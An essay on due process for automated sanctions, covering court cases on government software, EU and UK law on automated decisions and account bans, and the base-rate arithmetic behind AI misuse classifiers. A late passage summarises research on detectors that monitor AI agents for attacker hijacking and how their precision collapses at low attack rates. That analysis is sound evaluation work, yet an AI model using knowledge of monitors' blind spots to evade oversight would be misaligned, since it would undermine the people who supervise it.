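The first was *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), decided by the US District Court for the District of Idaho. Idaho used software to set annual care budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. An assessor visited each person and recorded their needs on a form, and the software converted the answers into a dollar amount. One woman's budget started at $24,477. The software subtracted $3,191 because of her age, added $8,882 because of her living situation, and made similar adjustments for the rest of the form.

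The state had built this tool from poor data. It began with 3,512 people's records and used only 733, or about 21%, after discarding those with errors or missing information. (The court said 66% went unused, which seems to exclude the first 1,300 discarded.) One discarded record listed a person's budget as $24 million. The state argued that the remaining sample was still large enough. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found.

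State officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of people, but they had never checked the actual number. A program manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly, but lawyers advised it to stop testing during the lawsuit.

Idaho once let people ask for a human to reconsider their budget, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. The state then abolished that step. The 62% is alarming, but it doesn't measure how often the software was wrong overall, because people with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to ask. The 58.6% in *Mathews* has the same problem.

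The remaining appeal process was close to useless. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and nobody had defined that phrase in writing. People whose requests failed weren't told why. At a later hearing, they couldn't use the scoring booklet used in their assessment, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal.

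The judge ordered the state to produce four plans within 90 days. It had to improve the tool and test it regularly, define "health and safety", let people use the relevant parts of the booklet, and make sure each person had a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. He also rejected the state's third attempt at a notice because an assessor could tick a box saying they had "verified" a change without saying how, though he wrote that he was "not requiring perfection".

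The plaintiffs won, and the parties settled in 2016, but the state still hadn't introduced a fair replacement for the system as of November 2025, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs. In 2023 the state asked for permission to keep participants from seeing the manual for a possible new tool. A judge ruled that withholding it throughout the process "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

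The second case concerned teachers' jobs. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with software from SAS, a company also sued over MiDAS. The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its margin of error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest category. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

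In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that they had no fair way to challenge their scores. SAS, which calculated the scores, kept its program secret from the teachers and the district, and the district didn't check the results. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access than any teacher, couldn't reproduce them. The district also admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's score.

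The judge compared this with an older case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their samples. The appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to have the samples tested independently. The judge reasoned that the teachers were in a worse position because "effectiveness", unlike cocaine in urine, isn't a physical fact. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district couldn't use the secret scores to fire people.

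The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too poor a measure to be rational. The judge wrote that governments may use "blunt tools", so a method can satisfy the constitution and still be quite bad. The district settled in October 2017, before trial, and agreed to restrict its use of such scores, according to the teachers' union AFT.

An AI company could likewise keep its classifier secret and still tell Mara which message it relied on and what it thinks the message means. A Houston teacher who saw only a final score had no such specific claim to dispute.

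### Canada's four levels

Courts usually get involved after the damage, but Canada tries to classify government systems before they go into use. Its federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019. The current version took effect in June 2025. A department completes a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Under the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level depends partly on how long the system's effects last and whether they can be reversed.

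The table's columns on notice and explanation follow the original 2019 scheme. Later revisions added more detail, particularly on what an explanation must contain.

| Level | Typical effect | Notice | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None required | General, such as a web page on common results | Software may make it |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Plain-language notice on the service's website | On request, after a refusal | Software may make it |
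| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Published description of how the system works | With every refusal | A person must make it |
| IV | Very high; permanent | Same as Level III | With every refusal | A person must make it |

On the Directive's scale, a one-hour suspension would probably be Level I. A ban might be Level II or III, depending on how much the user loses and how easily they can get it back. A mistaken police referral could easily be Level IV. The Directive doesn't apply to companies, so these are only analogies.

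The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive's rules apply even if an officer makes the final decision. This is useful because a department can't avoid the rules by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. In Canada, the rules would therefore have covered a scheme like HMRC's, even with staff deciding on each suspension.

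The scheme has weaknesses too. Departments score their own systems, and planning enough safeguards can lower a score enough to move the system down a level. A low level also doesn't show that a system is accurate. A system that wrongly blocked half of all harmless messages might still be Level I, because each mistake does so little harm.

### Why people tolerate speed cameras

Speed cameras are probably the most familiar form of automated punishment. Some US states ban them, but many countries have used them for decades. They seem to save lives. The Cochrane review *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Cecilia Wilson and colleagues, 2010) found 11% to 44% fewer fatal and serious crashes near cameras, although many of the studies it covered were weak.

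Maryland's system shows why speed-camera fines are relatively easy to defend. A camera measures a car's speed and photographs it, and the owner gets a ticket by post if the car was at least 12 miles an hour over the limit. At the time of the failure described below, the fine was at most $40 and added no points to the owner's licence. The owner could see the photographs and ask for a trial.

A speeding fine doesn't depend on what the driver was thinking. A driver late for a meeting and a driver who enjoys speeding have both broken the rule. Fining the car's owner also avoids the question of who was driving, since a camera can identify a car more easily than its driver. A federal appeals court accepted a similar arrangement for $90 red-light fines in *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009). That shortcut would be unacceptable if the penalty were prison. AI companies also have trouble identifying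 the person responsible, because a thief or the owner's brother may have used the account.

Even this simple kind of enforcement can go wrong. In December 2012 *The Baltimore Sun* reported that Daniel Doty had received a $40 ticket for driving at 38 miles an hour in a 25 zone. The photographs showed his car waiting at a red light with its brake lights on. A car travelling at 38 miles an hour covers about 28 feet in half a second, so anyone comparing two photographs taken moments apart could see that something was wrong, yet a police officer had signed the ticket. The newspaper later obtained an audit the city had withheld from the public, which put the error rate above 10%. Baltimore shut its cameras down in 2013.

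Doty could prove his innocence because the evidence came with the accusation. A driver wrongly ticketed for going 38 when they were doing 34 would have found that much harder. And many innocent people will pay $40 to avoid a morning in court, so the city hears about only some of its mistakes. Small penalties are easier to automate, but they also lead to fewer appeals that could reveal a broken machine.

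### Does a person have to decide?

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that programmers can change a policy while translating it into code, even when no official has decided to change it. In Colorado, for example, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

Citron wanted agencies to test their software and record which facts and rules led to each decision, and she wanted officials who hear appeals to explain how far they relied on the software. She also argued that the usual *Mathews* calculation undervalues an expensive investigation of a program, because finding one fault can correct thousands of decisions. That seems right, and Robodebt is a good example. No single debtor could afford such an investigation, but it would have cost very little per debtor.

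Citron was wary of automating decisions that call for discretion and more comfortable automating fixed rules. Robodebt complicates that distinction because its income averaging was a fixed rule, applied consistently, and was still unlawful. An automated penalty for a measurable violation is easier to defend only if the company measures the right thing.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that individuals should be able to challenge important AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They consider audits and testing insufficient because a system can improve overall and still make the wrong decision about one person. They draw on existing procedures such as credit card disputes and copyright takedowns. They also distinguish the procedure for complaining from the rights a person can rely on when complaining. Idaho's undefined "health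 and safety" test shows why this distinction matters. An appeal form doesn't help Mara much if she can't find out what would count as a good answer.

A right to contest works only if people use it, and few did in Michigan. Kaminski and Urban don't propose replacing audits with this right, and it would be a mistake to use their argument to do so.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers several arguments for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and finds that none justifies it. Humans are often inaccurate, and their reasons can also be hard to discover. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Roughly, a system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the results, so that about 90 in 100 of the accounts it scores as 90% likely to be breaking a rule are breaking it.

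This would be a big improvement on much of what governments have done. But even with perfect calibration, a company that automatically bans everyone scored at 90% will ban ten innocent people in every hundred it bans. If Mara is one of them, she needs a way to add the fact that the software lacked. Huq could fairly reply that a human reviewer who never asked her would lack it too. So she most needs a chance to change the decision with new information, and a human decision without that chance may not help her much.

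Cary Coglianese is the most optimistic about automation. He and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that government use of machine learning can fit within existing American law, including due process. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai argue that critics should compare software with real human decision-makers, who get tired, hold prejudices and treat similar cases differently. The Michigan case partly supports his view, because the state's investigators missed so many of the software's mistakes.

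Automated and human judgments are easiest to compare when someone can establish the right answer. A city can test a speed camera against a second instrument and compare both with a police officer's estimate. It is much harder to show that software judges Mara's intentions better than a person does, because the company may never find out what she intended. A good language model might well understand her chapter better than a rushed reviewer, but agreement between the two wouldn't prove that, since both could be wrong about the same people.

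Software also repeats a mistake in every similar case, whereas people tend to make different mistakes. Coglianese's side reasonably replies that a repeated mistake is easier to find and fix, as HMRC did fairly quickly with its payroll check. But this only helps if someone acts on the discovery, and Australia's department ignored the tribunals.

I think Huq and Coglianese are right that small penalties for measured violations don't each need human review. Their case gets much weaker as the penalty becomes harder to undo and the company has to guess what a user meant. Kaminski and Urban's right to contest then becomes essential, and for some penalties users must be able to exercise it before the penalty takes effect. Citron's audits are needed whatever the penalty.

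### Criteria for automated sanctions

A company should consider the following six questions together, without combining the answers into a single score. A procedure's low cost or speed shouldn't offset the harm of a penalty that could ruin someone's life.

- Can the company reverse the sanction, and how soon would it do so?
- How much could the person lose in the meantime, including work, reputation and liberty?
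- Is the violation a measurable fact, such as a file matching a known one, or a judgement about what someone intends?
- How common is the violation among everyone screened? If the base rate is very low, most flags may be false positives even when the system seems accurate.
- What could happen if the company waits? Urgency can justify a temporary measure before review, but it is a much weaker reason for a permanent one.
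- Can the company tell the person what it found, in time for them to answer? If it can't, someone who took no part in the original decision should check the evidence.

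## What rights to reasons and review do users have against a private AI company?

A banned user's rights depend mostly on where they live. Someone in Ohio who is banned by OpenAI has little to rely on except the terms they accepted. A user in Ireland may be entitled to reasons, a human review and a decision from an outside body, but each of those European rights has conditions that someone who has lost a chatbot account may not meet.

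### The United States: mostly the contract

Constitutional rights helped Idaho's disabled residents and Houston's teachers, but those rights bind only governments and those acting for them. The US Supreme Court defined the second group narrowly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A nonprofit had suspended two producers from New York's public-access television channels. The city had chosen the nonprofit to run the channels, and state rules required it to give out airtime first come, first served. But the Court held 5–4 that the nonprofit was a private body, so the producers had no free-speech claim against it. A federal appeals court reached the same result for YouTube in 2020.

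An AI company has weaker ties to government than that nonprofit did. An American court is therefore very unlikely to apply the due process test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to a user's ban, unless officials forced the company to impose it.

The user's contract promises much less than due process would. Under OpenAI's American terms, the company can suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, and a user who thinks this was a mistake "can file an appeal". Under Anthropic's consumer terms, the company can cut off access "without notice" if it believes the user has broken them. Neither set of terms promises a deadline, a human reviewer or access to the evidence.

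Because of the words "determines" and "believes," Mara might have to show in a lawsuit that the company acted in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that she was writing a novel. OpenAI's terms also cap most claims at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. For someone on a $20 monthly plan, that is $240, less than many lawyers charge for an hour. Companies can also invoke Section 230, the federal law that has defeated many suits by banned social media users, though it is less clear how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

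Still, published promises have some value. If a company advertised human review of appeals but had software reject them all, regulators could treat that as deceptive. That also gives companies an incentive to promise as little as possible.

### What GDPR Article 22 forbids

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds private companies as well as governments. Its Article 22 covers decisions made by software. The Court of Justice of the EU quotes the article in full in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

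Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's highest court treats this as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the user never objects.

European regulators' guidelines from 2018 explain what "solely" means in Article 22. A company can't escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must actually consider the evidence. This reading is sensible but leaves a large gap, because the decision falls outside Article 22 even when such a reviewer makes the same mistake as the software. Many of Michigan's investigators might have met this standard for reviewers.

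The GDPR's introductory text gives two examples of decisions that "similarly significantly" affect a person: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involved. Other factors in the guidelines are how long the effect lasts, whether it changes the person's circumstances or choices, and whether it excludes them from something.

Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. A company may automate a significant decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An AI company would probably rely on the contract exception, since clicking through general terms is poor evidence of explicit consent. It would argue that it can't offer the service safely without automatic bans. Under the guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, but an employer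 with tens of thousands of job applications may still need software to shortlist them. A company banning tens of thousands of accounts a day could make a similar argument.

When the company relies on the contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires it to let the user at least get a person involved, give their side and contest the decision. These steps can all come after the decision takes effect. If the contract exception holds, a company could ban Mara automatically and offer her a human appeal, but it couldn't let software reject the appeal.

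Paragraph 4 allows decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case. Credit agencies can mostly avoid such data, but chatbot companies can't, because people tell chatbots about things like their depression and divorces, and a classifier that screens for violence or self-harm processes all of it.

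### The proposal to amend it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed and clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would settle the most doubtful part of an AI company's argument in the company's favour.

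EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in a position paper that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker (EDRi, 2026). A first compromise draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its introductory text still contains the point about necessity, that a company isn't barred from using software just because a human could make the decision.

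EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament's talks had paused by December because its largest political group was split, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged.

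### Three rulings on Article 22

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21), ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, since the bank couldn't explain it and the agency wouldn't have to.

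The same problem can arise inside one company. Suppose a reviewer sees "violence: 97%" next to Mara's account and almost always confirms bans above 95%. The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit scores passed between two businesses, so a court would have to extend it to cover this case, but the same reasoning applies. Data on how often reviewers disagree with the score would support the company's defense better than the fact that it employs reviewers.

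*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerns the explanation itself. A mobile phone operator refused a woman (CK) a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that rated her very creditworthy. That score contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, so either the explanation was wrong or it described a different calculation.

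The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had "actually applied" to her data. However complex the processing was, the agency had to let her understand which of her personal data it had used and how they had led to the result. Sending her the algorithm or describing every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The court suggested that the agency could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome.

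The agency had also cited trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would expose its secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to a regulator or court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled that EU law doesn't permit a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

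The case closest to an account ban involved drivers in Britain and Portugal whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only raised the suspicion and that specialists in Kraków made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that the specialists' role was much more than a formality. They had sent the drivers standard messages, and Uber couldn't show what they had contributed to the outcome. The appeal court required Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers.

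The appeal court rightly put the burden of showing real human involvement on the company. Mara can't know whether anyone read her conversation, but OpenAI can log who opened it, for how long, and what they concluded.

### Is losing an AI account serious enough?

None of this helps a user unless the ban affects them significantly, and the Court of Justice has never decided whether losing an AI account counts as a significant effect.

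A casual user who plans holidays and settles arguments with ChatGPT would probably lose a challenge to a ban. They can switch to a similar chatbot the same day, so the ban affects them far less than a refused loan would. Their best argument would be that the ban's effects are permanent, particularly if the company deleted years of conversations or tried to stop them from ever opening another account.

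Someone who earns a living with the account has a better case. The Uber drivers lost their income, which made the effect hard to dispute. A freelance programmer who relies on Claude is in a somewhat different position, because Uber supplied the drivers' customers, whereas the programmer keeps their own customers and can buy a different tool. But a court might not find that distinction very persuasive if the ban comes two days before a deadline and cuts off access to half-finished work.

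A Dutch case about social media supports the professional user. In 2023 X (formerly Twitter) restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a legal researcher, after he shared an article about the EU's plans to fight child sexual abuse material. X's software apparently mistook the post for something connected with the abuse itself. In July 2024 an Amsterdam district court held that Article 22 applied. The restriction only made Mekić harder to find, but he used the account for his work. This is one lower court's view, and a public audience differs from a private tool. But if hiding a professional's posts can be significant, a permanent ban from software they use for work every day might be too.

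Mara, who writes for a living, falls between the casual user and the programmer. She may have drafts in the account, but she can write elsewhere. A court would probably ask whether she could export her work.

Whether an action meets the threshold also depends on its severity. A blocked reply wouldn't meet it for anyone, but a report accusing someone of child abuse or planning an attack easily would, even if the person only used the chatbot for recipes.

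### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services moderate what their users post. It is often more useful to a banned user than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it doesn't require the sanction to affect them "significantly".

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to send a statement of reasons when they suspend an account because of something the user provided. The statement must cover the facts, the law or contract term the user allegedly broke, how to challenge the decision, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. The reasons must be as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, and detailed enough for the user to pursue the available remedies effectively.

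Article 20 applies to a narrower group of services, online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public. Very small companies are exempt. Users get at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely" by automated means. If Article 20 covered the ban and the user on OpenAI's forum was right about the 16-minute rejection, OpenAI would have to show that someone qualified had been involved.

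Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform has to cooperate in good faith and pay the body's fees if the user wins. The body's decision isn't binding, so the company can keep a user banned even after a ruling in the user's favour.

It is hard to tell which parts of a chatbot these articles cover. Custom chatbots in a public catalogue and posts on a forum are published to other people, but private conversations are not.

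OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company's DSA report covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, the GPTs catalogue of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the Sora 1 video generator. It lists account terminations among OpenAI's moderation measures and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't specify which. OpenAI makes a helpful concession by including ChatGPT in the report, but it doesn't promise that every banned user can use Articles 20 and 21.

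Anthropic accepts only that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, and doesn't list them in its overview. A person banned from Claude over a private conversation therefore can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the DSA applies to them. Anthropic could tell them in one sentence of the ban notice.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had disclosed about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature. It was less clear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine, but Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that it does.

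OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. These include assessing the risks the service creates for society and paying for independent audits. They don't give Mara an appeal, because Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms and a search engine isn't automatically one. The designation could still help her indirectly if the Commission decides that wrongful bans are a risk OpenAI must reduce. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) predict in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that many such questions will depend on how the Commission supervises the service.

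### Stronger rules for workers, weaker ones elsewhere

Under Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital labour platform such as Uber. The people who oversee the platform's software need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform can't punish them for doing so.

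Article 11 also requires the platform to give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect and to answer a request for review within two weeks. These rights cover decisions that software only "supported", so the platform can't avoid them by adding a human to the process. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and workers in countries that are late may have trouble relying on it.

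The directive doesn't protect the freelance programmer banned from Claude, because a labour platform organises paid work and Anthropic only sells the programmer a tool. The driver and the programmer might lose the same income, but only the driver is entitled to a human decision. The distinction makes sense for most users, who don't depend on any single chatbot, but it will look increasingly arbitrary if clients or employers start requiring a particular AI tool.

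Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, made using listed high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Enforcing a chatbot's terms of use isn't on the list, so a banned user couldn't use Article 86 to demand an explanation.

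Even people covered by Article 86 may have to wait to use it. EU governments gave final approval to changes to the AI Act on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes include a new timetable for the high-risk rules (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of the rules for the listed systems now start in December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so people probably can't make much use of it before then.

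Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions. New Articles 22A to 22D replaced the British Article 22 in February 2026. A company no longer has to fit a significant automated decision into one of three exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data. But it must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which writes the European guidelines' approach into the statute.

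The change may make little difference to a banned user. Companies in Britain no longer have to show contractual necessity, but they owe users roughly the same safeguards as a company in the EU that has shown it. The exception for sensitive data could still matter a great deal to chatbot companies, for the reasons that apply to Article 22(4).

### Do reasons help people evade the rules?

Companies object to giving detailed reasons mainly because some of the people receiving them are criminals. A phishing gang with 500 accounts can learn from hundreds of ban notices, while an honest user needs only one explanation. If the notices specify which messages led to the bans, the gang can compare them with the messages that got through and adjust.

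The objection is strongest against the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores. Telling CK that a higher income would have got her the phone contract does little harm, because income is relevant and fairly hard to fake. The most helpful explanation for Mara would be that the system would have ignored her message if she had mentioned the novel. But that explanation would also help the man planning an attack on his old workplace, because anyone can mention a novel.

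Legislators have dealt with this in different ways.

| Law | What the person gets | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles it actually applied to their data | Trade secrets and other people's data, subject to a regulator's or court's decision |
| DSA Article 17 | The facts, the rule, any use of software and the available remedies | Detail beyond what is reasonably possible; the whole notice for deceptive, high-volume commercial content |
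| Platform Work Directive | Written reasons for the suspension or termination | No general exception for suspected fraud |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Anything that other EU or national law exempts |
| UK reform | Information about the decision and a chance to contest it | In access requests, information likely to prejudice the prevention of crime |

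The EU's Digital Services Act has the most practical solution. Its exception to the duty to give reasons is aimed at spammers and wouldn't cover one writer with one account. The reasons need only be as specific as "reasonably possible", which leaves companies some room to withhold details in sensitive cases. A company can also quietly investigate a gang with 500 accounts and ban them all at once, so the notices arrive too late to help the gang test what gets detected.

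Uber made a version of the secrecy argument in Amsterdam, and the appeal court found it disproportionate when drivers were losing their livelihoods without an explanation. That seems right as a default, but sometimes a company can't tell a user what it knows without revealing how it found out. This would be true if OpenAI had linked two accounts through an obscure technical trace or acted on a tip from a frightened relative.

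For those cases, the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is better than either full disclosure or silence. Someone independent sees the evidence and decides how much of it the user can have. The procedure's great weakness is that it is slow. An Austrian court found in favour of the claimant, CK, in October 2019, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice was still clarifying what the credit agency had to tell her. A banned user with a deadline next week would need the same check within days.

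## How often will an automated flag be wrong?

How much users need reasons and a review depends partly on how often companies accuse the wrong people. A company with an excellent classifier can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags when the violation is very rare, as planning an attack is.

### The arithmetic of a rare threat

The calculation uses four quantities:

- sensitivity, the share of real violators the classifier flags
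- the false-positive rate, the share of innocent users it flags
- the base rate, the share of everyone screened who is breaking the rule
- precision, the share of flagged users who are breaking the rule

The first three determine the fourth:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The top line is the violators the classifier flags, as a share of all users, and the bottom line is everyone it flags.

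Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 900 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who aren't. Its precision, the share of flagged users who are planning violence, is about 0.9%.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false. Here the false-positive rate is 0.1%, but more than 99% of the flags are false, so a company could truthfully advertise the 0.1% even though nearly everyone it flagged was innocent.

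If a human reviewer then confirms 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, 810 real planners and about 5,000 innocent people remain, so precision rises to about 14%. That is a large improvement, but if the company referred everyone left to the police, it would still report about six innocent people for each real planner. The two steps together would also miss 190 of the 1,000 planners.

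Odds make each step's contribution easier to see. Before any screening, there is one planner for every 99,999 other users. A flag multiplies the odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, which brings them to about 1 to 111. Confirmation by the reviewer multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which brings them to about 1 to 6. This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, and it doesn't establish how well real reviewers perform.

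For half of the classifier's flags to be correct without a reviewer, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000. To be reasonably confident that it had, the company would need to test more than 300,000 innocent users without a wrong flag.

### The same classifier on a common violation

Fake accounts created in bulk are much easier to flag correctly. Suppose they make up 5% of the 100 million accounts, and the classifier has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as before. About 98% of its flags would then be correct.

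| Share of users breaking the rule | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (planning violence) | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 20 (bulk fake accounts) | 4,500,000 | 95,000 | 98% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom. When precision is high, the company catches many more violators for each innocent person it flags, but it still flags 95,000 innocent people. If software bans them all, each of them needs a way to regain access.

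Real base rates vary just as widely. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke the company's election-integrity rules in about 0.002% of them. That is roughly five conversations if the percentage refers to the whole sample, so the true rate could easily be half or double. At 0.002%, fewer than 2% of the example classifier's flags would be correct.

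Other kinds of violation are common. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which reports on the company's stock-market filing. This is a share of revenue, not of users, and a few heavy customers could account for much of it. Still, the base rate clearly varies with the kind of misuse, so a company that quotes one precision figure for all its enforcement is averaging very different things.

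The choice of base rate can also make a test look reassuring. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict that an AI system is about to act unethically, sensibly reports precision at a stated base rate. It uses 8%, an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in. At 8%, almost 99% of the example classifier's flags would be correct, but that base rate is 4,000 times the one Anthropic measured for election abuse.

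### What test scores leave out

Developers often summarise a classifier in a single score, but the usual scores are a poor guide to precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows this for software that monitors AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control of them. One of the detectors would rate an attacked run as more suspicious than a normal run about 88% of the time. When the researchers set it to catch about 80% of attacks and assumed that 2% of runs were attacks, it produced 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. With attacks in 0.1% of runs, precision fell to 0.4%.

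Precision also depended on which harmless runs the detector had to tell apart from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. Mara, the thriller writer, is a hard negative. If a company tested a violence classifier on recipes and tax questions, the classifier could have a very low false-positive rate in that test and still flag half the crime novelists who use the service.

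*OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested whether language models could find employees who posed a security threat in a simulated company. Two models both scored 0.80 out of 1 for accuracy, but one reported three people for further investigation and the other reported 41. Anyone using the second model would be investigating a large part of the workforce, which the accuracy score does not show.

### Published false-positive rates

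The most useful published figures on AI misuse classifiers come from Anthropic and concern blocked replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes software that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

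The newer system works in two stages, much like the classifier and reviewer in the example, except that both stages are software. The first check uses little compute, so it can screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Because the first check doesn't block anything itself, Anthropic can let it flag more harmless exchanges.

Even if the system blocks only one in 2,000 harmless queries, most of its blocks are probably mistakes. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such a weapon, and the system caught every one, about 98% of the blocked queries would still be harmless. That error rate seems acceptable when the penalty is a lost answer and the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands. It would be far too high for banning people, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) treats these real-time blocks separately from sanctions such as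 suspension.

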